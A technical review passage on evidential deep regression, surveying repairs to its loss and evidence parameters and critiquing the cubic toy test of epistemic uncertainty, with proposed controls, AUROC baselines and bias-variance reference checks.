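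L′ does not remove the ambiguity. If σ² stays fixed, the network can still reduce the loss by lowering ν, and with it β, whenever the prediction has an error. The minimum is again at ν = 0, where L′ becomes the ordinary loss of a mean-variance network. The new loss therefore relies on slow training, as the old one did.

Meinert and colleagues write that they cannot fundamentally fix the problem, and they suspect that no method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly if it learns both purely by minimising a loss. In their re-analysis of depth estimation from photographs, the original epistemic score was nearly the same as the width s, which one would expect to measure noise. They still consider the method valuable when the score is used only to choose which predictions to send to a human, since its exact size matters less there.

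### Tying the two evidence counts together

Meinert and Lavin took the ambiguity as a reason to learn one quantity fewer. Real measurements supply information about both the mean and the variance, so they fixed the ratio between the two counts of virtual observations, ν and 2α, with a constant r that the developer chooses:

2α = rν

The network now has three free outputs, matching the three parameters of the Student-t distribution, and the loss no longer needs a penalty. With r = 1, α = 2 and s² = 9, ν must be 4, which gives an aleatoric variance of 14.4 and an epistemic variance of 3.6.

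The drawback is that the epistemic uncertainty now depends on the shape of the noise distribution's tails. If the noise is normal, the best fit has a very large α, so ν is also very large and the epistemic variance is close to zero. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the best fit has α = 2, and the model assigns a fifth of the variance to epistemic uncertainty even with unlimited data.

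The constraint also limits the epistemic variance relative to the aleatoric variance. Because α must be above 1, ν is above 2 when r = 1, so the epistemic variance is less than half the aleatoric variance. For the epistemic standard deviation to reach 19 at x = 6 on the cubic, the noise estimate would have to be at least 27, nine times the true noise. A larger r relaxes the limit, but Meinert and Lavin admit that fixing r in advance leaves the overall scale of the two uncertainties unknown, so users have to rescale them afterwards.

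Their paper extends the method to several outputs by replacing the normal-inverse-gamma distribution with a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, which lets the network learn how the errors of different outputs are correlated. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, still described theirs as the only study that learns the parameters of a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution.

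Meinert and Lavin tested it on inputs within the training range. They drew 300 noisy points around a circle, dense on one side and thinning to almost none on the other. The network received the angle and predicted both coordinates. Across 100 trained networks, the evidence dropped significantly where the data were sparse, though not in every network.

The pattern depended strongly on the number of points. With fewer, the networks overfitted badly, and with many more, the evidence was high all the way round. High evidence is reasonable once the sparse side has enough examples, and Meinert and Lavin found that the predictions there had become good too. This test is fairer than the cubic one because the loss has some data in the region of interest, but for the same reason it doesn't test a region with no data.

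Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, tested the constraint on a much larger problem. They trained networks to replace slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They compared the original penalty, with λ = 0.01, with the constraint 2α = ν. (The conclusion of the paper gives the constraint as α = 2ν, but the formulas use 2α = ν.)

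On clean data, the two versions were equally accurate, with an average relative error of about 0.00003. Their estimates of what the paper calls systematic uncertainty, β/(α − 1), were well calibrated. The epistemic part, which the paper calls statistical uncertainty, was much too small for the actual errors in both versions, and slightly smaller with the constraint.

Bahl and colleagues also added noise to a limited region, collisions whose products have a combined mass close to 200 GeV. The version with the penalty did significantly worse in this test, so they continued only with the constrained version. That version recovered the shape of the noisy region when the noise was 1% or 10% of the amplitude, but it blurred the edges at 0.1%. It also misjudged the amount of noise when the region was narrow. An ensemble whose members repel each other followed the true noise almost perfectly, down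 to a region half-width of 1 GeV.

For epistemic uncertainty, the more relevant experiment removed every training example between 160 and 240 GeV and kept such examples in the test set. The three methods differed as follows:

- The repulsive ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose inside the gap and returned to its usual level outside it.
- A Bayesian neural network's epistemic uncertainty also rose in the gap, but it stayed higher than usual over the whole mass range.
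- Evidential regression gave flat estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, as if there were no gap.

The abstract says that all three methods identify noise or gaps in the training data, which could be read as saying that evidential regression detects gaps. The paper reports the result for evidential regression in a single sentence, without a plot, so it deserves less weight than the other two results. It is still what one would expect from extrapolating ν. The amplitude varies little across the gap and is about equally easy to learn on both sides, so the outputs on either side are similar, and a smooth network gives similar values in between.

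All three methods still predicted well in the gap. Bahl and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the amplitude and expect much worse predictions where it varies more. Because the evidential network's uncertainty is flat, a user could not use it to tell these situations apart.

A variation on the same idea would have the network output virtual data. Wang (2026), in *ELECTRIC*, a method for reconstructing images from CT scans, suggests predicting a count n, a mean and a measure of scatter. The standard Bayesian update then turns these into the four parameters, starting from a weak prior with values ν₀ and α₀:

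ν = ν₀ + n

α = α₀ + n/2

One count sets both kinds of evidence, so 2α and ν can differ only by a constant. The update also raises β when the virtual mean disagrees with the prior mean, as real data would. This guarantees that the outputs are values some data set could have produced. Wang has not tried this approach. The paper's experiments use the usual four outputs, which Wang treats as useful heuristics rather than exact Bayesian uncertainties. The count n would still be a network output, which the network would extrapolate outside the training data like any other.

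### Keeping the gradients alive

Two repairs from 2024 address a different problem, in which the network stops learning from some of its training examples. Both start from the functions that keep ν, α and β within their allowed ranges.

Ye and colleagues studied the case where α is close to 1, which makes both variances very large. The softplus function is almost flat there, so changes in the raw output hardly change α. At a raw output of −5, the gradient is only 0.7% of what it would be without softplus, compared with 50% at a raw output of 0. They conclude that the network cannot learn from such examples. This is strictly true only in the limit as α approaches 1, or if the network uses ReLU instead of softplus. With softplus, learning becomes extremely slow.

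Their remedy is an additional loss term:

L_U = −|y − γ| ln(exp(α − 1) − 1)

The logarithm is the inverse of softplus, so it equals the raw output for α. The new term therefore rewards a higher raw output in proportion to the error, and its gradient does not fade as α approaches 1. The term works against the evidence regulariser, which lowers α in proportion to the same error. For large α, the two effects nearly cancel if their weights are equal. If the new term has the larger weight, nothing in the formulas stops α from growing, because β can grow with it and keep s² constant.

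To test the remedy, Ye and colleagues started networks in the problem region by giving them a strongly negative bias for α. On the cubic, the original network stayed in that region and predicted high uncertainty at every input, while the network with the remedy left it. They also measured calibration error on depth estimation from indoor photographs. This error is the difference between the observed share of outcomes below a predicted limit and the intended share.

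| Loss | Started near α = 1 | Ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.225 | 0.198 |
| Original loss | 0.226 | 0.137 |
| With the new term | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The improvement from an ordinary start is large, and it is more relevant than the improvement from a start near α = 1, which nobody chooses on purpose. The photographs in this comparison come from the same collection as the training data. Ye and colleagues also report better detection of unfamiliar photographs. Their analysis does not address the ambiguity of ν, and L_U, like the rest of the loss, acts only at training inputs. On the cubic, they judge by eye that the new band matches the error between 4 and 6, and whether it does depends on how the four outputs extrapolate.

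Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, were concerned with accuracy. They had noticed that evidential networks often predict worse than ordinary ones and blamed this on ν. The likelihood corrects a prediction with a force of

(2α + 1) ν |y − γ| / (ν(y − γ)² + 2β(1 + ν))

For α = 2, β = 9 and an error of 3, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude 0.33 when ν is 1 but 0.008 when ν is 0.01. The network can therefore respond to a hard example by lowering ν, after which the prediction barely improves.

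These figures assume that β stays at 9 while ν falls, which increases s from 3 to 21. If β falls along with ν, so that s stays at 3, the force is still 0.33. The prediction therefore gets worse when the network widens its distribution to accommodate errors, but not when it moves along the valley of constant width that Meinert and colleagues described.

Wu and colleagues add the squared error divided by the total variance to the loss, holding the variance constant so that this term affects only the prediction. They say this guarantees a gradient everywhere. By their formula, though, the added gradient is also proportional to ν/(1 + ν). In the example, before weighting, it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.007, about as fast as the gradient it was meant to support.

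The term probably also helps by restoring much of the influence that large errors have in ordinary regression, which could well explain the better accuracy. Because the Student-t distribution has heavy tails, the likelihood gives very large errors almost no influence on the prediction. With ν = 1 and an error of 60, the likelihood's gradient with respect to the prediction has a magnitude of 0.08, and the new term adds 6.7 before weighting.

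The root mean squared error was lower than the original method's on eight of nine standard regression datasets and the same, to two decimals, on the ninth. On the Boston housing data, for example, it dropped from 3.06 to 2.67, and on the concrete data from 5.85 to 5.82. The negative log-likelihood improved on six datasets, stayed the same on one and got worse on two. On two datasets about how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the error and the calibration both improved slightly. On movie-review sentiment, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.52, but the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.11.

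Wu and colleagues did not test any inputs outside the training data. If their term makes a network learn difficult points faster, it could weaken the epistemic signal, because that signal comes from slow learning. Their plots for one drug dataset fit this concern only in part, because total uncertainty dropped much sooner during training than with the original loss but was comparable at the end.

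### Taking the evidence from the data's density

None of these changes gives the network information about where its training data lie. The Natural Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues does, as *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, describes. It first converts the input into an internal representation z. A normalising flow, a kind of network that estimates probability densities, then calculates how common such representations were in training, and the evidence is

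n = N_H · p(z)

where N_H is a constant that sets the scale. A separate network predicts what the evidence says about the outcome. The standard update combines both with a prior to give a normal-inverse-gamma distribution.

Suppose N_H is 1,000 and the prior evidence is 1. At a density of 0.1, the network has 100 virtual observations, and its prediction depends almost entirely on what it learned. At a density of 0.000001, it has 0.001 virtual observations, and its prediction is nearly the prior, with the wide uncertainty the developer chose. Low density itself lowers the evidence, so the method doesn't rely on a raw output for ν sloping in the right direction.

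According to the survey, the method's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well the flow estimates densities. It also depends on the representation. If the first network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same z as a familiar one, the density is high and the model is confident. Regression training can encourage this because it rewards a network for discarding features that don't help predict the training outcomes, including features that would have shown that the input was unusual.

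Most users have not adopted any of these repairs. *EviDep* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the severity of depression from audio and video recordings, cites Wu and colleagues on vanishing evidence but trains with the original likelihood and penalty. *Trust It or Not* gives the same likelihood and penalty for its 3D reconstructions.

Liu and colleagues report that their epistemic estimate helps to identify predictions with larger errors, and that both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates generally rise when they degrade the recordings. These results are useful for deciding which cases a clinician should review, but they do not show that the network separates missing knowledge from noise, because both estimates contain the factor β/(α − 1) and rise with it.

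## Why the cubic test flatters a method, and controls that show it

The epistemic score of an evidential network depends on how fast the network learned each region and on how its outputs happen to continue beyond the data. On the cubic test, the score still tends to widen in the right places, partly because almost everything a score could follow on y = x³ increases towards the edges of the training range and keeps increasing outside it.

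An uncertainty score is distance-aware if it rises because an input lies far from the training inputs, and difficulty-driven if it rises where the function is hard to learn. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a distance-aware score, but both kinds produce much the same plot on x³. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise a similar concern about OOD tests in general, that the result depends on the particular shift as well as on the quality of the uncertainty, and that a method can do well through a mechanism unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

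### Four quantities that rise together

The table gives four quantities along the positive half of the cubic. The last column assumes that the network's predictions start near zero, so their error early in training is about the size of the target.

| x | Distance beyond the data | Size of the output | Slope | Error early in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
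| 4 | 0 | 64 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 75 | no examples |
| 6 | 2 | 216 | 108 | no examples |

Output size, slope and early error already grow steeply inside the training range, where the distance to the training data is zero. A smooth network usually continues a trend past the last example, so a score that tracks any of these three quantities will keep rising beyond x = 4.

In the earlier comparisons, each method's uncertainty depends on at least one of these quantities. The spread of Monte Carlo dropout grows with the contributions of the hidden units, and therefore with the size of the output. In an ensemble, the width of the band beyond the edge of the training data depends on how much the members' final slopes differ. If the slopes vary by about 10%, the standard deviation at x = 6 is about 10 for a slope of 48 and 0.2 for a slope of 1. Evidential regression lowers ν most where the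 early errors are largest.

Choi and colleagues build the size of the output into their formula. Their network predicts a size R and a direction vector d, and for a single-valued target the estimated standard deviation works out as

σ = R √|‖d‖² − 1|

Suppose the length of d has the same 0.1% error at every input, so the error contains no information about where the data lie. If the prediction follows the cubic's tangent beyond x = 4, the standard deviation is 4.0 at x = 4 and 10.1 at x = 6. The band widens by a factor of 2.5 because the prediction grows by that factor. The paper's plot may reflect more than this growth, but the cubic test cannot show whether it does.

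The two-input experiment of Schleibaum and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The score may depend more strongly on the cubed input because it gives more weight to the input that matters more. The cause could equally be the size and slope of the cubed term, since moving the cubed input from 3 to 4 adds 37 to the output, while the same change in the squared input adds 7.

### Scores that need no learning

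On the cubic test, every input outside the training range has a larger |x| than every input inside it, so |x| used as an uncertainty score has an AUROC of exactly 1. Any score that increases with |x|, such as the slope 3x², also has an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Computing |x| requires neither a network nor training data.

The size of the prediction does about as well. If a network fits the curve inside the training range and follows the tangents beyond it, |prediction| is below 64 inside and above 64 outside, so the AUROC is again 1. If the prediction levels off at 64, as it might with tanh units, the AUROC is still 1. Even if it falls in a straight line from 64 at the edge of the range to 0 at ±6, the AUROC is 0.75, because the cubic is so flat in the middle that most inputs inside the range have small predictions.

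An untrained ensemble also passes the cubic test. With ReLU units and biases that start at zero, doubling x doubles every member's output, so the members' disagreement grows in proportion to |x|. In a large ensemble it grows at the same rate on both sides, and the AUROC is 1. A researcher can therefore run the same networks untrained before crediting training for the widening band.

Small changes to the test make these trivial scores fail. The next table gives AUROC values, calculated rather than measured, for an idealised network that fits the function well and has densely spaced training inputs.

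| Test | \|x\| | \|prediction\| | Distance to nearest training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, trained on −4 to 4, tested to ±6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with 10 added to every input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with 1,000 added to every output | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cubic with a gap from −2 to 2, tested in the gap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat function with a hard middle, tested to ±6 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

An AUROC of 0.5 can mean that a score ranks points correctly on one side of the training range and wrongly on the other. For example, if 10 is added to the inputs, the training range runs from 6 to 14, and |x| ranks every point above 14 correctly and every point below 6 wrongly. Pooling the two sides hides this, so it helps to compute AUROC for each side separately.

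The distance to the nearest training input scores 1 throughout, so it is the standard to match with one input feature. With many features, it has the weakness that *NOMU* describes, because it treats irrelevant features like important ones. A neural network is worth the extra computation only if it does better than this distance with many features.

Other summary scores can be inflated in the same way. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses an Epistemic Uncertainty Coefficient, the correlation between a model's epistemic uncertainty and the sparsity of the training data. It estimates sparsity with a kernel density estimate, which smooths the training inputs into a density curve. Suppose that, on a grid from −6 to 6 for the cubic test, sparsity is constant inside ±4 and rises with the squared distance beyond that range, roughly as a narrow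 Gaussian kernel implies. Using |x| as the uncertainty then gives a coefficient of about 0.69, and using |x³| gives about 0.89.

In the same work, a network of sigmoid units had a lower score but more realistic epistemic uncertainty, which illustrates the coefficient's limits. The work's own test problem, a noisy sine wave, is a better design than the cubic. Stretches with data, each with its own noise level, alternate with stretches without data, so uncertainty has to rise and fall several times along the axis.

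### A gap in the middle of the cubic

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, tested the cubic with a gap in the training data. They drew 100 training inputs from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, with a noise standard deviation of 3, and examined the uncertainty between −2 and 2. The gap reverses most of the quantities in the first table. The distance from the data is large there, but the output is below 8 in magnitude and the slope is below 12, both smaller than anywhere in the training data.

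Three methods gave results similar to the researchers' two references, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with near-exact inference. Two of them were linearised Laplace and an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member back towards its own random starting point. The third was the researchers' own method, which trains 20 extra output layers on shared features and penalises them for having similar slopes, then discards them and applies Bayesian regression to the features.

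Most of the other methods, which included dropout and ordinary ensembles, showed little uncertainty in the gap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had recommended an ordinary ensemble after the usual test, which has the same cubic function and noise but no gap.

Why should a model be uncertain in that gap at all, when a smooth curve through it would be right? A second dataset from Thakur and colleagues provides the argument. They added a term to the cubic:

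y = x³ + 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x)

The extra term reaches almost 20 inside the gap, but at x = ±2 and beyond it is at most 0.37, far below the noise. Training data from the two functions are therefore practically indistinguishable, and a model that gives a narrow band in the gap will be right about one function and badly wrong about the other. Thakur and colleagues used this dataset to test how well the features adapt to new data, but it also works as a check on uncertainty.

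The comparison doesn't include an evidential network, so we can only infer how one would behave on this problem. The early errors are smallest next to the gap, which should leave ν high there, and a smooth network would carry that high value across the gap. The epistemic score should then be lowest where there are no data. Bahl and colleagues got a flat estimate from evidential regression across a gap in their physics data, which gives this inference some support.

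Thakur and colleagues also measured the relative change in epistemic uncertainty from outside the gap to inside it, which is positive when the gap is more uncertain. Their written formula divides by the uncertainty inside the gap, which would limit the change to 100%, but they report changes of up to 416%, so they must have divided by the uncertainty outside it. On a yacht dataset with the middle third of one input held out, the change was +72% for a Gaussian process, +27% for an ordinary ensemble and −52% for dropout.

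On the Boston house price dataset, with the gap in the number of rooms, all nine methods were less uncertain in the gap, including the reference method, a Gaussian process (−16%). When the reference method also fails, the likelier explanation is that the gap isn't far from the data. Each control therefore needs a method that ought to pass, run on the same samples.

### A function that is hard in the middle

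A gap in the training data separates distance from the function's size and slope. To separate distance from difficulty, the hard part of the function has to lie in the middle of plentiful data, with easy parts at the edges. The extra term from Thakur and colleagues is a convenient choice when used alone, with training data covering the whole range from −4 to 4. It oscillates with an amplitude of up to 20 near zero and is nearly flat beyond ±2.

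A rise in the score around x = 0 is reasonable if the network fits badly there, because a better model would reduce that error. The two kinds of score differ beyond ±4, where a distance-aware score rises. A score driven by difficulty peaks in the middle, declines towards the edges and may well keep declining outside. An evidential network should show this second pattern if errors early in training determine ν, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

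The closest published experiments cover only inputs within the range of the training data. Meinert and colleagues describe the evidential score around their narrow pulse, but not beyond the ends of the data.

Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

with x between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of x². To the left of 0.4 the function goes through seven or eight oscillations with almost no noise. To the right it is smooth and very noisy. Because of how they drew the inputs, the left 40% of the range contains only about 18% of the examples, so a score that follows either difficulty or sparsity should be high there.

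On the left, the ensemble's predictions were clearly wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty stayed low and it overestimated the noise instead. The explanation given is that regularisation limits the complexity of every member, which keeps them all from fitting the oscillations. They make the same error, so their predictions agree. An ensemble can therefore pass the cubic test without being sensitive to difficulty or moderate sparsity, and an evidential network can pass it by being sensitive to difficulty alone.

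### Farther out, and in other units

The usual plot stops at ±6, only two units beyond the data, but it can be extended without retraining the network. At x = 20 the true value is 8,000 and the tangent from x = 4 gives 832, which is 7,168 too low. The next table shows the epistemic bands at x = 20 for four cases. The ensemble is the one with a slope standard deviation of 5, and the evidential networks are the earlier examples in which the raw output for ν falls or rises by 1 per unit of x.

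| Method | Half-width of a ±3 standard deviation band at x = 20 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a prior standard deviation of 24 | 72 |
| Ensemble | 240 |
| Evidential, raw output for ν falling | about 73,000 |
| Evidential, raw output for ν rising | 2.4 |

Only the evidential network whose evidence falls covers the truth, but its band is ten times as wide as its error, which is no more sensible than the ensemble's narrow band. At ±20, coverage of x³ is no longer a useful criterion, because a model without knowledge of cubics could get the right width only by luck. The shape of the uncertainty curve is still informative. A distance-aware score levels off or keeps rising away from the data, and doesn't fall back to the values it has inside the data. Extrapolated evidence can rise or fall, and may do so differently on the two sides.

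Changing the units is just as easy. A researcher can add a constant to the inputs or outputs, or multiply the inputs by 10, and train again. None of these changes affects which inputs are far from the data relative to the spread of the training inputs, so a distance-aware method should give a band of the same shape once its length scale is retuned, if needed. A band that follows the size of the output will change shape. The researcher has to apply the shift after standardising the data, because standardising would undo it. The argument for this control is based on how the scores work, not on published runs.

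### More inputs, and noise that varies

With one input, 20 training points cover the range from −4 to 4 with gaps of only about 0.4. The same spacing takes 400 points with two inputs and about 10 trillion with ten. In problems with many inputs, most of the space between the smallest and largest training values is therefore empty, so unfamiliar inputs are no longer just those outside the training range. A network can extrapolate perfectly beyond that range, yet the unfamiliar inputs it receives may all lie in gaps within it.

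The two-input test with a circular hole in the data, which dropout failed and a Gaussian process passed, is a published control for this. Djupskås and colleagues gave the Gaussian process 500 training points and the dropout network 10,000 to match their quality of fit. Dropout therefore had plenty of data around the hole, which makes its failure harder to attribute to a lack of data.

The cubic test can also hide a score's confusion of noise with missing knowledge, because its noise is small and the same everywhere. The confusion then widens the whole band by a similar amount, so the band's shape doesn't reveal it. A better test has more noise in the middle than at the edges. With 1,000 examples and the ten effective parameters assumed earlier, the uncertainty about the curve is about 0.3 where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and about 1.2 where it is 12. Both are small next to the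 noise, so an epistemic band that widens to several units in the noisy middle includes some of the noise.

Published experiments cover parts of this. In the pulse experiment, noise affected the evidential score. Amini and colleagues changed the penalty when they ran their cubic with a noisier centre. The version of the cubic that Choi and colleagues used separates noise from distance, but not size from distance.

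Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 with 50 training points. Near the data, the variance increased for the Gaussian process and for dropout and stayed about the same for the Bayesian neural network. In the gap, it increased for all three, and the dropout band still had the same width everywhere. Some increase is correct, because noisier observations constrain the curve less. A closer comparison is difficult because they typically left the observation noise out of the Bayesian network's predictions.

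This confusion between total and epistemic bands is common on the cubic. probly's comparison plots total uncertainty. The same notebook prints an average "sample std" of 29.8 for the Bayesian network, which looks like a large epistemic uncertainty. But the code takes a single standard deviation over ten draws and all 400 inputs, so the number mostly measures how the prediction changes along x. A true spread of 30 at each input could not have produced the network's NLL of 1,430 outside the training range. Plotting the aleatoric, epistemic and total bands separately and computing the AUROC for each would avoid the confusion.

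### Seeds and settings

One good plot from one seed is compatible with almost any failure rate. If a method fails on 10% of seeds, a single run looks fine nine times out of ten, while 20 runs include at least one failure 88% of the time. If all 20 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. If 50 runs all succeed, that upper limit is about 6%.

The average over seeds is a poor summary because it hides failures. Suppose that 40 of 50 networks report a standard deviation of 20 at x = 6 and the other ten report 2. The average of 16.4 seems adequate, but one network in five gives a dangerously narrow band. Defining failure in advance and reporting how many seeds fail is more useful. Under one reasonable rule, a run fails if the median score on either side of the training range is no higher than the 95th percentile inside it.

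Thakur and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in the neural linear model, an ordinary network with Bayesian inference on its last layer only. Without regularisation, training rarely produced high uncertainty in the gap. It did so for some random initialisations of the larger networks, but small networks failed consistently. A paper that showed only one of the successful runs would have misrepresented the method.

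Choosing settings after seeing the test results is a subtler way to get a lucky result. Amini and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for the cubic after seeing how each value behaved outside the training range. Training length can be chosen the same way. Meinert and colleagues trained an ordinary mean-variance network to estimate depth from photographs and examined its standard deviation after 26,000 and 45,000 updates. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar from unfamiliar photographs, so someone who looks at the unfamiliar photographs first can stop training at whichever point supports their claim.

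*Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) trains models that predict a whole function from a few example points, with an explicit loss term that raises epistemic uncertainty far from those points. This term produced high uncertainty beyond the training range. Giving it a large weight made the uncertainty very high and also worsened the average test loss. The developer therefore largely decides how wide the uncertainty band is outside the data, and a plot of the band widening there shows that the term works as designed.

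One control is to fix λ, the learning rate and the training time using held-out data from inside the training range, and to evaluate outside it only once. But this may select the wrong model. Thakur and colleagues compared a heavily regularised model, which was nearly as confident in the gap as on the data, with an unregularised one that was properly uncertain there. The two models' test log-likelihoods were almost equal, but the overconfident model's was slightly better, so the standard selection procedure would have picked it.

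Their workaround keeps the models in the top 10% on validation likelihood and selects the one whose output layers differ most. This selection relies on a preference for diversity and uses no data from the gap. A more revealing control is to report results outside the training range for every setting that ties on validation data. If λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 fit equally well and one gives no epistemic uncertainty at x = 6, the method's behaviour there depends on a choice that the data can't guide.

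### The controls in one table

The two middle columns give the expected behaviour. Where the last column has "inference", the expectation comes from how the methods compute their scores.

| Weakness of the cubic test | Control | Distance-aware score | Difficulty-driven score | Published runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, slope and early error rise with distance | Train on 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x) from −4 to 4, test to ±6 | Rises beyond ±4 | Peaks in the middle, may fall beyond ±4 | Meinert and colleagues and Jiménez and colleagues, inside the data only |
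| No gap | Train on −4 to −2 and 2 to 4, test between | Rises in the gap | Lowest in the gap | Thakur and colleagues, without evidential regression |
| Plot stops at ±6 | Predict out to ±10 and ±20, each side separately | Rises or levels off | Grows enormously or collapses | Inference |
| Result may depend on units | Add a constant to inputs or outputs, or rescale the inputs | Same picture | Changes with the size of early errors | Inference |
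| One input | Two inputs with a hole in the data | Rises in the hole | Stays low if the edge of the hole is easy to fit | Djupskås and colleagues, for dropout and a Gaussian process |
| Small, constant noise | Four times the noise in the middle, 1,000 examples | Hardly changes in the middle | Rises with the noise | Meinert and colleagues |
| One seed, judged by eye | At least 20 seeds with fresh data, and the share that fail | Few failures | Depends on how each run trained | Thakur and colleagues, for neural linear models |
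| Settings chosen with the outside in view | Fix them on in-range data, report all that tie | Similar for all of them | Varies with λ and training time | Thakur and colleagues, for regularisation |
| Total and epistemic bands confused | Plot and score each separately | Epistemic band rises | Epistemic band follows the errors | Amini and colleagues, plots only |
| No baseline | Score \|x\|, \|prediction\| and an untrained ensemble | Beats them once the function or gap changes | May do no better than \|prediction\| | Inference |

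### What the plain cubic is still good for

The cubic test is a reasonable first check because anyone can compare the plot with the known curve and noise. Meinert and colleagues made this comparison and found that the evidential noise estimate was far too low.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Distance, size, slope and early error all push a score upwards beyond ±4, so a method whose band stays narrow there is unlikely to flag unfamiliar inputs in harder conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of distance-aware methods pass and 70% of the others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is distance-aware by about 1.4, and a failure divides them by 6.

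Some failures on the test don't count against the method. A model that already contains the right formula should stay confident beyond the data. A network can also fail because its training went wrong, as happened when Ye and colleagues deliberately chose a bad starting point. The plot is useful in that case too, because it makes the fault easy to see.

The stronger versions of the cubic test need little extra work. The gap control changes only the line of code that draws the training inputs. The TorchUncertainty tutorial takes about eight seconds per network. At that speed, ten controls with 20 seeds each take less than half an hour.

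## Checking epistemic uncertainty against a known answer

The controls for the cubic test check where an uncertainty score rises and falls. They don't give the value it should have at any input, because that depends on the errors of networks trained on other samples, and a single trained network provides only its own error. In a simulation, the researcher has chosen the function and the noise, and so can repeatedly draw a new training set, train again, and measure how widely the fitted curves scatter and how far their average lies from the true function.

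### Drawing new data and training again

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the function, the noise, the number of examples, the network and the training settings.
2. Draw many training sets, and train several networks with different seeds on each.
3. Record every network's prediction at each point of a grid.
4. Split the average squared error at each point into the three parts below.
5. Train the method under test on one training set at a time and compare its epistemic variance with those parts.

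Write f(x) for the true function, f̂(x) for one network's prediction, and f̄(x) for the average prediction over all training sets and seeds. With D for the training set and s for the seed, the expected squared error of a prediction is

E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f(x))² + Var_D(E_s[f̂(x)]) + E_D(Var_s[f̂(x)])

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the error the networks share. The second is the data variance, which comes from training on one particular sample. The third is the procedural variance, which comes from the seed.

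Suppose the true value is 125, and networks trained on three training sets, with two seeds each, predict 108 and 112, 114 and 118, and 116 and 122. The overall average is 115, so the squared bias is 100. The averages for the three training sets are 110, 116 and 119, and their variance is 14. The variances between seeds within each set are 4, 4 and 9, or 5.7 on average. The expected squared error is therefore 119.7, but the variance among the networks accounts for only 19.7 of it.

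With 100 training sets, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, and with 20 sets by about 16%. Using few seeds per set also causes some procedural variance to be counted as data variance, a tenth of it with ten seeds. Neither error matters much when a method is wrong by a factor of ten.

### The cubic test with a yardstick

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) call the spread of models fitted to redrawn training sets the reference distribution. They argue that an evidential network's epistemic uncertainty should be close to it, because the network is meant to express how uncertain an ordinary network's fit is. The reference distribution depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser, so they do not regard it as the ground truth, and a fair comparison uses the same three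 for both.

They ran this comparison on the cubic, with a noise variance of 9 and training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. For each size, they drew 100 datasets and trained a mean-variance network with one hidden layer of 32 units on each for 5,000 epochs. They then trained evidential networks of the same size with either an inner or an outer loss. The inner loss is the Student-t loss of Amini and colleagues, which averages the likelihood over μ and σ² before taking the logarithm. The outer loss averages the negative log-likelihood over μ and σ².

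The evidential predictions closely matched the average of the reference networks' predictions, but the epistemic uncertainty did not match their spread. With the outer loss, the distribution over μ shrank towards a single point, and adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 did not help. With the inner loss, the results depended heavily on the run. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks from different initial weights on the same 1,000 examples, the evidential outputs varied widely.

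This experiment is weaker evidence against the method of Amini and colleagues than against evidential training in general. Its penalty rewarded spread-out distributions at every input, whereas theirs lowers evidence in proportion to the error. The comparison was also made by eye, and the plot for the inner loss shows one run.

A second experiment, with yes-or-no outcomes, did measure the mismatch, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1. The distance from the reference was fairly large both inside and outside the training range, and the pattern was much the same for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5.

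Jürgens and colleagues explain why λ can't fix this. A penalty on concentrated distributions sets the total epistemic uncertainty over the training inputs at a level that depends on λ, whereas the reference distribution's total depends on the noise and the number of examples. The two totals agree only if λ happens to be right for that problem, and even then the uncertainty may be assigned to the wrong inputs. Like Meinert and colleagues, they conclude that only comparisons between inputs are meaningful.

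### Errors that all the networks share

On the cubic, a method could match the reference distribution exactly and still be far too confident outside the training range. If every network follows the tangent from x = 4, all the predictions at x = 6 are 160, while the true value is 216. The variance of the predictions is then zero, but their squared bias is 56², or 3,136. The next table uses a case more favorable to the method, in which the slopes vary with a standard deviation of 5.

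| x | Variance of the predictions | Squared bias | Share of the expected squared error that the variance covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 169 | 13% |
| 6 | 100 | 3,136 | 3% |
| 8 | 400 | 65,536 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 900 | 419,904 | 0.2% |

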